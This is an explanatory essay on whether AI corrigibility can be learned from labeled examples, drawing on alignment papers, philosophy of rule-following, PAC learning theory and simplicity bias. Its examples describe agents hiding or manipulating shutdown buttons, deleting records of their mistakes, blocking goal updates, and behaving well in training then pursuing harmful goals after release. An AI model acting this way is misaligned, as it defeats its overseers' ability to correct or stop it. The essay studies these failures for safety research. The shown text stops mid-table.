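# Can Corrigibility Be Learned from Labeled Examples?

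## What is corrigibility, and what would it mean to learn it from examples?

In AI research, corrigibility is an agent's disposition to let the people responsible for it correct, modify or stop it, and to preserve their ability to do so. The person or group responsible for an agent is called its principal. An agent without this disposition might hide its mistakes, talk its operators out of an update or disable its own off switch. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, introduced the concept, and Robert Miles suggested the name.

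*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), the paper that brought the term into the research literature, explains why an agent might resist correction. A goal is usually better achieved if the agent keeps pursuing it, so an agent with a faulty goal has a reason to resist having that goal corrected. This holds even if the agent fully understands that its programmers meant to give it a different goal.

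One might
 try to teach an AI system corrigibility by example. People would describe many situations and behaviors, label each behavior as corrigible or not, and train the system on these labeled examples, hoping that it generalizes correctly to situations unlike those in its training data. Whether that could work depends partly on what "corrigibility" means, and researchers have used the word for rather different things.

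### Three definitions

Soares and colleagues set four minimum conditions:

1. The agent must tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It must not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It should tend to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least tell the programmers.
4. It must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems, which means that any agent it creates must be corrigible too.

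All four conditions are necessary for corrigibility, but the list is open-ended, so an agent that meets them all might still not be corrigible for a reason nobody has written down yet.

For the special case of a shutdown button, they add five requirements on the agent's utility function, the numerical score of outcomes that it tries to maximize. The function must give the agent a reason to shut down when someone presses the button, no reason to prevent the press, and no reason to cause it. It must favor building other agents only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, the agent should do its normal job.

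Alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2017), in an essay also called *Corrigibility*, uses the word "in the broadest possible sense". He wants AI systems to help their user find out whether the system is the right one, correct any mistakes, stay informed about the system's behavior, make better decisions, clarify preferences, acquire resources and remain in effective control of them, make sure that all this continues, "and so on". Nearly every item on this list involves active help, whereas the 2015 conditions mostly rule out resistance. The source of the behavior also differs, because Christiano's agent tries to satisfy its overseer's short-term preferences. It switches off when told to because the overseer prefers that at the moment.

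Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, once regarded corrigibility as a loose collection of pleasant properties. In *0. CAST*, Harms (2024) instead argues that obedience, transparency, caution, low impact and willingness to accept shutdown all come from one simple underlying property. In Harms's working definition, a corrigible agent cautiously regards itself as a flawed tool and focuses on giving its principal the power to fix its flaws and mistakes. Harms also rejects Christiano's approach and does not expect corrigibility to emerge by itself from training a system to satisfy people's local preferences.

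The three definitions differ when a household robot notices that its owner pays too much for electricity and could sign a cheaper two-year contract in her name. The 2015 conditions neither require nor forbid signing, as long as the robot deceives nobody and stays easy to switch off. Christiano's list favors helping her save money, but also keeping her informed and in control. Under Harms's definition, saving her money does not in itself make the robot more corrigible, and signing a contract that she did not ask for and cannot easily undo makes it less so. Three people who each labeled behavior using a different one of these definitions would agree about a robot that hides its off switch, but they might well disagree about the contract. A system trained on their pooled labels would then learn from conflicting examples.

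Later authors have not settled on one version. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) describe a corrigible agent as one that follows a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose AI models whose overriding objective is to empower designated people to guide, correct and control them. Nayebi (2026) restates the five earlier shutdown requirements as the definition. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) applies the term to goals, and calls a goal corrigible if it allows changes requested through designated channels. These versions share the disposition described in this section's first sentence and differ mainly in how much else they require.

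### Why anyone would try examples

A more obvious plan is to write corrigibility as a formula. Soares and colleagues tried this for the shutdown button alone. Their simplest design gives the agent its ordinary utility until somebody presses the button, and a fixed payoff for shutting down after that. The problem with this design is the size of the payoff.

Suppose the ordinary task is worth 100 points and the programmers have an even chance of pressing the shutdown button. The agent can hide the button, which lowers the task's value to 95 points and cuts the chance of a press to one in ten. If shutdown is worth 80 points, the agent hides the button, because that averages 93.5 points and leaving it alone averages 90. If shutdown is worth 120 points, the agent does better by frightening the programmers into pressing the button. Alarming behavior that lowers the task's value to 95 and raises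 the chance of a press to nine in ten averages 117.5 points, against 110 for doing the job quietly. Setting the value of shutdown at exactly 100 gives the agent no reason to do either in this toy case, but Soares and colleagues knew of no design that met all five of their requirements. Harms later proposed a formal measure of corrigibility in general, then added a note that the attempt "failed catastrophically".

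People use many concepts they cannot define, and machines have learned some of these from labeled examples. Nobody has a usable formula for what visually distinguishes a cat from a dog, yet machine learning separates the two well, given enough labeled pictures. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) base their research program on this observation. They find it reasonable to expect the same of whatever fuzzy concepts a system needs to understand what its user wants, and their first assumption is that a system can learn a user's intentions "to a sufficiently high accuracy". Their aims include corrigibility, since the problems they hope to solve this way include agents with an incentive to prevent their own shutdown.

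Leike and colleagues also argue that if any course of behavior avoids all the problems on the list, then some reward function exists that would lead an agent to behave that way. This is true but fairly weak, because it leaves open whether labels from real people would lead a learner to that function or to a similar one. They acknowledge that current methods perform poorly outside the range of their training data, but call this "relevant but not contradictory" to their assumption.

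The analogy with cats shows that a model can learn a fuzzy concept, but it is less reassuring on two other points. First, most pictures that people submit to a pet classifier look much like its training pictures, whereas people need corrigibility most in situations they have not yet encountered. Second, a cat gains nothing from being classified as a dog, but an AI system might gain something from appearing corrigible when it is not.

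### Eight cases and three rules

A small training set illustrates the difficulty. A robot does chores for its owner, who is its principal. In every case below, the owner gives the order, and a neighbor hears it and sees everything the robot does.

| Case | Situation | What the robot does | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The owner tells it to stop vacuuming. | It stops. | Corrigible |
| 2 | The owner tells it to stop trimming the hedge. | It keeps trimming. | Not corrigible |
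| 3 | The owner asks for its complete records of the day. | It hands them all over. | Corrigible |
| 4 | The owner asks for its complete records of the day. | It deletes the entry about a vase it broke and hands over the rest. | Not corrigible |
| 5 | The owner tells it to accept a new goal, quiet work instead of fast work. | It accepts the change. | Corrigible |
| 6 | The owner tells it to accept the same new goal. | It blocks the update. | Not corrigible |
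| 7 | The owner tells it to report any fault in its off switch, and the switch jams. | It reports the fault at once. | Corrigible |
| 8 | The owner tells it to build a helper robot with a working off switch. | It builds one without a switch. | Not corrigible |

Each row is a labeled example that describes a situation and a behavior and gives a person's label for it. Together, the rows touch on all four of the 2015 conditions. A learning algorithm uses such examples to adjust a classifier, a function that assigns a label to a case, until the classifier's labels match the person's. The classifier will then label any new case it is given.

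At least three rules fit these eight cases, and the classifier might have learned any of them. An obedience rule, which is to obey whoever gives the latest order, fits because the robot obeys in cases 1, 3, 5 and 7 and disobeys in the other four. An approval rule, which is to do what an observer would approve of, fits because the neighbor would be content with the robot in the odd-numbered cases and unhappy with it in the even-numbered ones. A control rule, which is to keep the principal able to correct you, also fits. The person who wrote the labels had the control rule in mind, but nothing in the table distinguishes it from the other two.

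The three rules agree here because of how the cases came about. The training distribution is the range of cases, with their frequencies, from which the examples come, and in this one nobody but the owner ever gives an order and the observer never misses anything. When the cases that a system meets later differ from those it trained on, researchers speak of distribution shift. Three modest shifts are enough to separate the rules:

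- A guest tells the robot to lock the owner out of its settings, and it does. The obedience rule makes this corrigible. The control rule does not, and most onlookers would object too.
- The owner tells the robot to stop while it is bandaging a child's cut, and it stops. Under the obedience and control rules this is corrigible, but an onlooker might well want it to finish the bandage.
- The owner has ordered a weekly summary, and the robot writes one so smooth that every reader is satisfied, though it omits a fault in the robot that she would want to repair. She has her summary, and a reader who knows nothing of the fault approves. Only the control rule condemns it.

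When several rules fit the examples, which one a learner ends up with depends on its inductive bias, meaning its tendency to prefer some rules over others. It might favor shorter rules, or rules built on features that are easy to detect. A preference for easily detected features could work against the control rule, because the robot can recognize an order from a few words of speech but needs considerable foresight to judge whether its owner will still be able to correct it next month. A proxy is a rule that matches the intended concept on the examples but differs from it elsewhere. If the labeler meant the control rule, the obedience and approval rules are both proxies for it.

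### Three claims about a system that "has learned corrigibility"

Someone who says a system has learned corrigibility may mean that it reproduces people's labels on familiar cases, that it labels new cases correctly, or that it acts in line with those labels. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

Reproducing the labels is the easiest to check, because researchers can hold back some of the labeled cases during training and compare the classifier's answers with the person's. Christiano gives decent reasons to expect success. If an agent is considering an action precisely because it would manipulate the user, it should not be hard to predict that the user would object, and judging whether someone is being misled is easier than devising the deception. But Christiano adds that this discussion mostly applies on the training distribution, and grants that learned corrigibility may not be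 robust. Christiano considers adversarial training the most plausible remedy, in which people search for cases that the system gets wrong and train it on them. Harms similarly says that current methods should let AI systems imitate corrigible behavior fairly well, "at least within familiar settings".

A classifier can label all eight cases correctly and still get new cases wrong. One that learned the obedience rule would do this. It would also label eight thousand cases correctly if they all came from homes where only the owner gives orders. Testing it on held-back cases from the same source would not reveal the error, because only the owner gives orders in those cases too.

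Acting accordingly depends on the agent's policy, which is separate from its ability to label cases. Leike and colleagues define a policy as a mapping from everything an agent has done and observed so far to probabilities for its next action. An agent might label every case correctly and have a policy that ignores the labels, or one that uses them to work out what to conceal. One example is the agent that knows its programmers intended another goal and resists the change anyway.

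Engineers can connect the two through reward modeling, the method that Leike and colleagues propose. One model learns from a user's feedback to score behavior, and a training process then adjusts the policy to earn high scores. Leike and colleagues count it as an advantage that engineers can check separately whether the scoring model matches the user's intentions and whether the policy does. But a policy under pressure to score well will tend toward whatever the scoring model rates highly, including behavior it rates highly by mistake. Leike and colleagues cite an automatic score for machine translation that is a poor proxy for quality and gives degenerate results when engineers optimize for it directly. Soares and colleagues raise a similar objection to penalizing deception, that an agent that still has a reason to mislead will search for ways of influencing people's beliefs that fall outside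 the penalty's definition. In both situations the search produces unfamiliar cases, so the distribution shift comes from the agent as well as from the world.

Good behavior in familiar cases is also weak evidence of a corrigible disposition. Soares and colleagues point out that it is easy to make a simple agent shut down at the press of a button. The problems begin when an agent is capable enough to consider disabling the shutdown code, dissuading the programmers from pressing the button, or building a successor without one. A robot vacuum that stops on request, but could not have considered any of these options, has not been tested in the situations where its owner wanted it to be corrigible.

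## How many different rules fit the same examples?

Three rules fit the eight household cases, and more could be written. Whenever a possible case has no label, at least two rules fit all the labeled cases, because they can agree on those and differ on the unlabeled one. Philosophers studied this problem long before anyone thought of teaching a machine to be corrigible. Mathematicians later worked out how many examples are enough to overcome it, under assumptions that matter a good deal for corrigibility.

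### Grue and quus

One piece of copper that conducts electricity is evidence that all copper does, but one man in a room who is a third son is not evidence that every man in the room is one. The two inferences have the same form, so something else must make the first one good, and the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed how hard it is to say what that is.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) presents Goodman's example of an invented color word, "grue." An object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before some future time t, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before t. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. These observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two rules predict different colors for an emerald first examined after t.

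Whether a word's definition mentions a date depends on which words we start with, so the date in "grue" is not a reason to reject it. To show this, Goodman added a mirror-image word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before t and green otherwise. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic words would have to define "green" as "examined before t and grue, or not so examined and bleen", and they could object that our word is the one that mentions a date. Because the two vocabularies are symmetrical, no test of grammar or definition can distinguish the good words from the bad ones.

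The rule "accept correction during training and resist it afterwards" has the same structure as "grue", and it worries AI researchers. It fits every label that a system receives in training. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Learning Theory* describes the worst result of a bad inductive bias as a model that behaves just like an aligned one during training and then pursues harmful goals after its release. A system with goals of its own might have a motive to follow this rule, whereas nobody has a motive to believe that emeralds are grue.

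Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) gives an example of two rules that fit the same cases. In the version described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), a person who has never dealt with numbers larger than 57 has to work out 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A skeptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All her past sums fit both operations, so perhaps she should answer 5 if she wants to go on using the word as before.

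The skeptic grants that she remembers everything and knows her own mind perfectly, but asks which fact about her makes 125 the answer that agrees with what she meant. Kripke's puzzle is about the person who supplied the labels, because her past labels may not settle what she meant by them, whereas Goodman's is about how a learner should extend its evidence.

She might point to a general instruction that she had in mind, such as "count both heaps together". But the skeptic can give the words of the instruction a bent reading too. She might point instead to her disposition to answer 125. Kripke had three objections to that:

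- Dispositions run out, because some numbers are too large for any human brain to add.
- People can have a disposition to make mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will say that 19 + 19 is 28, and if dispositions fixed meaning, that would be the right answer to what he meant.
- What a person would answer is a different matter from what she ought to answer.

The objection about mistakes applies to labeled examples. If "corrigible" meant whatever the labelers would mark as corrigible, no labeler could mislabel a case.

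Simon Blackburn defends the appeal to dispositions by arguing that a person may have dispositions about sums she will never meet, just as a fragile glass would break on Alpha Centauri even though nobody will ever take it there. Paul Boghossian replies that the glass would still be the same sort of object on Alpha Centauri, whereas a person who could add extremely large numbers would need a brain the size of the universe. A milder version of this objection applies to anyone who defines the right label as the one people would give if they understood everything about a case. It is unclear how much one can improve a labeler before the answers stop being evidence of what the original labeler meant.

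### Entrenchment, shared practice and simplicity

Goodman's own solution was entrenchment. When two hypotheses have the same record of success, he prefers the one whose words people have used more in past predictions, which favors "green" over "grue". This describes how people choose, and Goodman thought it a mistake to demand further proof that they choose well. Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, objects that the facts about entrenchment are no more accessible than the facts they are supposed to replace, and that Goodman therefore faces much the same problem as Kripke's adder.

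Entrenchment is a better practical guide to machine learning than this objection suggests. In the human writing used to train a model, "green" appears constantly and "grue" almost never. With corrigibility, however, entrenchment may favor the wrong rule. People have described behavior as obedient or disobedient for centuries, whereas the AI sense of "corrigible" is recent. A learner that favored familiar categories would probably lean toward the obedience rule.

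Kripke's solution, offered on Wittgenstein's behalf, relies on the community instead of a private fact. People count someone as meaning addition by "plus" if her answers agree with theirs often enough, especially in easy cases. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* gives the same account of color words, so that a woman means green by "green" if her use of the word agrees with ours. This practice helps a shopper who wants five apples tell which grocers count as she does. But a community can check agreement only on cases its members have met.

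Some philosophers have used this idea to develop a Wittgensteinian account of AI alignment. They argue that no instruction fully determines how it should be applied. People follow instructions in similar ways because they share training, psychology, social groups and culture, and a machine that receives only the words has none of this background. Engineers commonly respond by adding exceptions after something goes wrong, or by listing in advance everything they care about. A machine told to pack oranges as tightly as possible may squash them. If its owners forbid squashing, it moves on to the next-best plan, which may damage something else they forgot to mention.

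The philosophers propose instead to show a system commands together with the ways people carry them out in many contexts. People from varied backgrounds would also mark the system's own attempts as satisfactory or unsatisfactory, without explaining why, and the system would connect each mark with facts about the person who gave it. The system would thus learn from labeled examples and a record of who labeled them. That record could be useful for a word like "corrigible", which researchers define in several ways, because a learner could recognize that two conflicting labels came from people with different standards.

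The same philosophers admit that their methods do not settle what to do in a truly new situation. Suppose a chess player with one minute per move knocks over some pieces and spends half the minute putting them back. It is unclear whether those seconds count. An official can make a new rule, but that rule will have gaps too. The philosophers hope that people with similar training usually react alike even in new situations, and that a system exposed to enough of the same practice would react the same way. They describe computers as rigid followers of formal rules, but this fits modern language models rather poorly because they have learned from an enormous record of human practice. That makes the philosophers' hope more plausible than their description of computers would suggest.

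Most people first suggest that a learner should take the simplest rule that fits, since addition looks simpler than quaddition. Kripke rejected simplicity as an account of meaning because it can help someone choose between two hypotheses about a fact but cannot supply the fact. His objection matters less for a learner that only has to predict labels. Goodman's symmetry is a more serious problem, because "all emeralds are grue" is a shorter statement than "all emeralds are green" for people whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen".

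Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that an encoding that makes one hypothesis short can be exchanged for another that makes it long, and that nothing in a learning problem determines which encoding is right. Counting adjustable numbers is no more reliable as a measure of simplicity. The sine curves y = sin(αx) have only one, α, yet choosing the right α can match any pattern of labels on arbitrarily large sets of points.

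### Counting the rules that remain

How many rules fit the same examples depends on which rules the learner considers. Suppose we describe each case by ten yes/no features, such as whether the robot told its owner the truth, whether its off switch still works, whether she can undo what it did, whether it is morning, and whether a neighbor is watching. That makes 2^10, or 1,024, possible cases. A rule gives each case one of two labels, so there are 2^1,024 possible rules.

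If people label 1,000 different cases, the other 24 can still take any combination of labels, so 2^24 (16,777,216) rules fit. For each unlabeled case, exactly half of those rules say "corrigible" and half say "not corrigible". A learner with no preference among the rules can only guess, even though it has labels for almost 98% of all possible cases. Labeling 23 more would still leave two rules that disagree about the last one.

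There are far fewer candidates if the learner considers only conjunctions, which are rules such as "the robot told the truth and the off switch works". A conjunction can require each feature to be present, require it to be absent, or ignore it, so ten features give 3^10, or 59,049, candidates. (There is one more, the rule that nothing is corrigible, which the first corrigible example eliminates.) The candidates that fit all the examples so far form what the computer scientist Tom Mitchell named the version space, and learning consists of shrinking it.

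The theory of "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant founded in 1984, is the standard way to work out how many randomly drawn examples are enough to learn a rule that is probably nearly right. The answer depends on ε, the error rate that people will tolerate, and δ, the chance they will accept of drawing a misleading set of examples.

Call a rule bad if it would mislabel more than a fraction ε of new cases. A bad rule gets one random example right with probability below 1 − ε. It gets m independent examples right with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is smaller than e^(−εm). If there are |H| candidate rules, the chance that any bad one survives all m examples is less than |H| × e^(−εm). Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for m gives:

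m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

For the conjunctions, ln|H| is ln 59,049, or about 10.99. With ε and δ both at 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3.00. Their sum before rounding is 13.98, and dividing it by 0.05 gives 279.6, so 280 random examples are enough for at least a 95% chance that every conjunction still in the version space labels at least 95% of new cases correctly. For the unrestricted rules, the same formula gives 14,256 examples, nearly fourteen times the number of possible cases.

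A helpful teacher can do much better than random drawing. Suppose the right rule is that the robot must tell the truth, keep its off switch working and leave the owner able to undo what it did, while the other seven features do not matter. Five examples are enough:

| What the teacher shows | Label | Rules left |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | 59,049 |
| A case with all ten features present | Corrigible | 1,024 |
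| A case with only the three important features present | Corrigible | 8 |
| The first case again, but the robot lied | Not corrigible | 4 |
| The first case again, but the off switch is broken | Not corrigible | 2 |
| The first case again, but the owner cannot undo the result | Not corrigible | 1 |

The first example eliminates every rule that requires some feature to be absent. Each feature is now either required or ignored, which leaves 2^10 rules. In the second example, the seven unimportant features are missing and the label is still "corrigible", so the right rule cannot require any of them. That leaves 2^3 rules, one for each combination of the three important features that a rule could require, including none. Each negative example then removes one feature and changes the label. This proves that the feature is necessary and halves the number of remaining rules.

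Fewer than five examples would not be enough, because a single corrigible example cannot show an unimportant feature both present and absent, and each important feature needs its own negative example. Sally Goldman and Michael Kearns defined the teaching dimension of a class of rules as the number of examples a perfect teacher needs for the hardest rule in it. The teaching dimension is 11 for these conjunctions, excluding the rule that nothing is corrigible, and 1,024 for unrestricted rules, because even a perfect teacher has to label every case.

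People could choose examples of corrigibility the way the teacher in the table did, by changing one thing at a time and looking for the changes that flip the label. But that teacher already knew which three features mattered and that the learner would consider only conjunctions, while people who label corrigible behavior know neither.

The 280-example guarantee is also limited to new cases from the training distribution. As Sterkenburg and colleagues explain, the classical theory assumes that training cases and new cases are independent draws from the same distribution. Suppose guests, rather than the owner, give 1% of the orders during training. A rule that gets every guest order wrong and every other order right has an error rate of 1%, within the 5% that the guarantee permits. If the robot then moves to a hotel where guests give 40% of the orders, the same rule is wrong 40% of the time.

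The guarantee also assumes that the right rule is among the candidates. If corrigibility involves an exception or an "or", no conjunction captures it, and more examples will only lead the learner to the best conjunction, which will still be wrong. A wider class of rules is more likely to contain the right one, but the learner will need more examples to find it. A rule also cannot distinguish between cases whose features are identical. If none of the ten features records who gave the order, the same request will look identical whether it comes from the owner or a burglar.

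### Learning from good examples alone

So far the learner has had labels of both kinds, but people often have only good examples, such as records of an assistant behaving as it should. A learner that starts with too narrow a rule will eventually meet a good example that the rule excludes, but one that starts with too broad a rule may never discover its mistake, because even the rule "everything is corrigible" fits every possible good example.

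E. Mark Gold formalized this worry in *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967). Gold's learner receives an endless list of examples from an unknown set and guesses the set after each one. Every member of the set eventually appears in the list. The learner succeeds if it eventually reaches the correct guess and never changes it. Gold proved that no learner can succeed on every set in a collection that contains all the finite sets and at least one infinite set.

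The proof orders the examples so that the learner never stops changing its guess. Suppose the learner has to identify a set of whole numbers and at first sees only 1s. The set might be just {1}, so a successful learner must eventually guess {1}. Once it does, it sees only 2s until it guesses {1, 2}, then only 3s, and so on. The full list contains every whole number, but the learner never settles on that answer. A learner that avoided this by jumping to "all whole numbers" would be wrong about some finite set, and no further positive example would correct it.

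Negative examples remove the obstacle. A learner that sees labels of both kinds can go through a numbered list of candidate sets and always guess the first one that fits the labels so far. It eventually settles on the right set because each wrong candidate earlier in the list eventually conflicts with a label. This is a good reason to include examples of non-corrigible behavior, although success "in the limit" puts no bound on how long learning will take.

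Gold's result also depends on an infinite sequence of candidate rules, each covering more cases than the last. The 59,049 conjunctions contain no such sequence, so a learner can succeed on positive examples alone by always choosing the narrowest conjunction that fits them. The two corrigible examples in the teacher's table would have been enough for that learner.

The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum gave a Bayesian reason for preferring narrow rules, which he called the size principle. Suppose the good examples are drawn at random from the set of corrigible cases. If the correct rule covers |h| cases, each case has a 1/|h| chance of being drawn, and a given sequence of n examples has probability (1/|h|)^n. Among rules that fit all the examples, narrower ones therefore make those examples more probable, and their advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples.

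In the ten-feature example, the right rule fixes three features and leaves seven free, so it covers 2^7, or 128, cases. A looser rule that requires only a working off switch covers 512. If both rules seemed equally likely at first, one good example favors the right rule by 4 to 1, three favor it by 64 to 1, and five by 1,024 to 1. Against the rule that everything is corrigible, which covers all 1,024 cases, five good examples favor the right rule by 32,768 to 1. The learner never needs to see a bad example, because random examples would be unlikely to all have the same three features if the rule did not require them. Gold's theorem still holds, but it covers every order of examples, including orders an opponent chose to mislead the learner, whereas the Bayesian learner assumes that examples arrive at random.

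The size principle explains why a learner need not accept overly broad rules, but it also favors absurdly narrow ones. After three different good examples, a rule that counts only those three cases as corrigible has a likelihood (128/3)^3, or nearly 78,000, times that of the right rule. Only an inductive bias in the learner's prior, its estimate of how plausible each rule was before it saw any examples, can keep it from choosing the narrow rule.

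The size argument also depends on how people collected the examples. If they first choose situations and then label whatever the robot did, as in the household table, the corrigible cases are not random draws from everything corrigible, so the argument gives no reason to prefer the narrower rule. If they instead collect demonstrations of good behavior, but only from homes where the owner gives all the orders, a learner that follows the size principle will treat the absence of guests as evidence. It may then classify every response to a guest's request as not corrigible, even a polite refusal to lock the owner out.

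### Which rules do neural networks tend to learn?

Modern classifiers are usually neural networks, which compute their answers from large numbers of adjustable weights rather than choosing from a short list of candidate rules. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which Chiyuan Zhang and coworkers replaced the labels in a standard set of training pictures with random ones. The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly. Networks that can do this can represent far too many rules for a classical guarantee to apply, yet the same networks did well on new pictures when the labels were real. Many researchers attribute this to a bias toward simple rules.

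Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, tested this in a small world much like the ten-feature one. They used seven yes/no features, which make 128 cases, and trained networks on labels for 64 of them. About 18 billion billion rules (2^64) fit those labels. A learner that chose among these rules at random did no better than chance on the other 64 cases. Networks with a strong simplicity bias did far better when the target rule was simple.

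To check that the bias was responsible, Mingard and colleagues weakened it by increasing the spread of the networks' random starting weights. The networks then did significantly worse on simple targets. On very complex targets, both the strongly and weakly biased networks did poorly. In a comparison of three targets, the rule that the strongly biased network learned most often was typically simpler than the target.

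Their measure of complexity, K, is roughly the number of bits needed to describe a rule's 128 answers in compressed form. About 2^K rules have complexity K, so complex rules vastly outnumber simple ones. But the probability that a network with random weights computes any particular rule falls roughly as 2^(−K). The two effects cancel, so simple rules have a real chance despite being few. In the weakened networks, the simplest rules were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average rule, but this was not enough to offset the number of complex ones. An earlier version of the work, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), adds evidence that ordinary training produces rules roughly in proportion to their probability under random weights.

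*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) reviews evidence that common network designs and starting weights strongly favor simple, compressible rules. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) finds that keeping a network's weights small, a standard technique, also very strongly favors rules that a short program can compute.

Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that nobody has justified, in general, the step from "networks favor simple rules" to "networks favor the right rules". The classical theorems depend on how many rules a class allows, or more exactly how flexible the class is, and not on how simple each rule is. Any list of 59,049 rules gets the same guarantee from 280 examples, even if every rule on it is very complicated. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem that links the simplicity of a single rule to success on new cases. A preference for simple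 rules is therefore a substantive assumption about the problem. It may hold because the world is simple, because of how people assemble datasets, or only in certain fields such as image recognition. In *Solomonoff induction* (2026), Sterkenburg also doubts that the bias of neural networks is a proxy for a universal standard of simplicity.

For corrigibility, the bias could easily favor a proxy such as the obedience rule. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* recommends being suspicious when a hard problem seems to have a simple solution, because that solution probably relies on superficial features that will fail outside the training context.

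Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, describe when a network should give up a simple shortcut. They treat learning as an attempt to describe the training data in as few bits as possible, counting both the rule and whatever the rule fails to predict. Suppose the obedience rule takes 50 bits to describe and the control rule takes 200. If the obedience rule mislabels one training case in a hundred, and correcting each mistake takes 10 bits, the corrections add an average of a tenth of a bit per example. Beyond 1,500 examples, they add more than the 150 bits saved by using the simpler rule, so the control rule gives the shorter description. If the obedience rule makes no mistakes in training, because only the owner ever gives orders there, the control rule never gives the shorter description.

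The numbers here are invented, but on a partly artificial benchmark, Marty and colleagues found that networks moved from simple features to complex ones in the order this theory predicts. More data helped when it ruled out a shortcut. In other conditions, less data was better because it kept the network from learning complex, unreliable cues. So the value of collecting more labels depends partly on whether they include cases that the shortcut gets wrong.

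Most of these results also describe networks that begin with random weights. Anyone who builds a corrigibility classifier today will probably start from a language model, and its earlier training on a vast amount of human writing affects which rules it learns easily. UK AISI considers how each design choice affects a network's bias an open research question, and describes most current explanations of how language models fail on unfamiliar inputs as stories told after the fact. Theory cannot yet predict which of several fitting rules a network will learn from a given set of labels, so researchers have to train the network and test it on cases where the rules give different answers.

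## Is corrigibility one concept or a family of behaviors?

People who label behavior as corrigible or not usually assume that the corrigible cases have something in common. If one principle explains them all, a learner that finds it can apply it to any new case. If the cases only resemble one another in various ways, the learner can only judge a new case by its similarity to the old ones.

### Games and furniture

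The classic discussion of such categories, in Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), uses games as its example. Chess and tennis have winners and losers, but a child's game of throwing a ball against a wall and catching it does not. Some games take skill, while others depend only on luck. Wittgenstein argued that games are connected by "a complicated network of similarities overlapping and criss-crossing" rather than by a feature they all share. He called this family resemblance because relatives may share a nose, a build or a way of walking without any one trait being common to the whole family.

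Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, tested whether everyday categories have a family resemblance structure. They illustrate it with four items, AB, BC, CD and DE, where each letter stands for a feature. Each item shares a feature with the next, but no feature occurs in all four, and the first and last items share none.

They chose six categories (furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing) and 20 members of each, ranging from obvious to marginal, such as "chair" and "telephone" for furniture. Four hundred students listed the items' attributes. Each item was given to 20 students, who had a minute and a half to describe it. An attribute's score was the number of category members that had it, so an attribute shared by 12 of the 20 pieces of furniture scored 12. An item's family-resemblance score was the sum of its attributes' scores.

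Four of the six categories had only one attribute that applied to all 20 members, and the other two had none. Some of these attributes, such as "you eat it" for fruit, also applied to many things outside the category. Yet the scores closely matched other people's earlier ratings of how typical each item was of its category. The correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons, where 1 would be a perfect match. In a second experiment, another 400 students named three categories for each item, and the typical members belonged more exclusively to their own category.

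A third experiment used pictures of narrower categories such as cars, chairs and lamps. Cars have many attributes in common, but people still found some more typical than others, and typicality again correlated with family resemblance. So a range from typical to marginal cases doesn't prove that a category lacks a common core.

Feeling that a category has a core does not prove that it has one. When Rosch and Mervis described their results, people generally insisted that the members of each category must share many attributes, even if they could not name one that had no counterexample. Rosch and Mervis attributed this belief to the most typical members. The five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, while the five least typical had two. For clothing, the numbers were 21 and zero. People who think of the best examples when they hear a category's name will find many shared attributes,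 and may then assume that the rest of the category shares them too.

### What a learner can do with resemblance

People can learn a category that has no common feature. In their last two experiments, Rosch and Mervis invented categories of letter strings to control which letters the strings shared. Strings that shared more letters with the rest of their own category, and fewer with the contrasting one, were easier to learn and quicker to identify afterwards.

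A machine could learn corrigibility in a similar way. Suppose that behavior labeled corrigible tends to have five traits: the robot obeys, reports what it did, keeps side effects small, makes its actions easy to undo, and pressures nobody. The machine could give one point for each trait and label behavior with three or more points corrigible. No single trait would be necessary, and the score would probably work well for household tasks.

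Suppose the owner now asks the robot to design its own replacement. The robot obeys, reports every step, disturbs nothing else, stays in a cupboard in case she wants it back, and leaves the decision to her, so it scores five out of five. But the replacement is so complicated that she will never be able to find a fault in it. Someone who applied the principle "keep the principal able to correct you" would notice this problem immediately. The score doesn't reflect the problem because it counts only traits that mattered in household cases, where nobody built anything the owner could not understand.

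More labels would help only if people agreed on them, and people often disagree about cases near the edge of a category. In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) asked students in two sessions whether various things belonged to various categories. On borderline cases, such as whether bookends are furniture, the students disagreed with one another and often changed their own answers between sessions.

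### Cora and Ink

Harms believes that corrigibility does have a simple principle behind it, and in 2024 wrote 48 very short stories to convey it. In 39 of them a corrigible servant named Cora deals with her principal, Prince. In the other nine, a similar servant named Ink behaves in ways that Harms considers not corrigible. Together they amount to a set of labeled examples:

| Agent | What happens | Label | Connection to Prince's control |
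|---|---|---|---|
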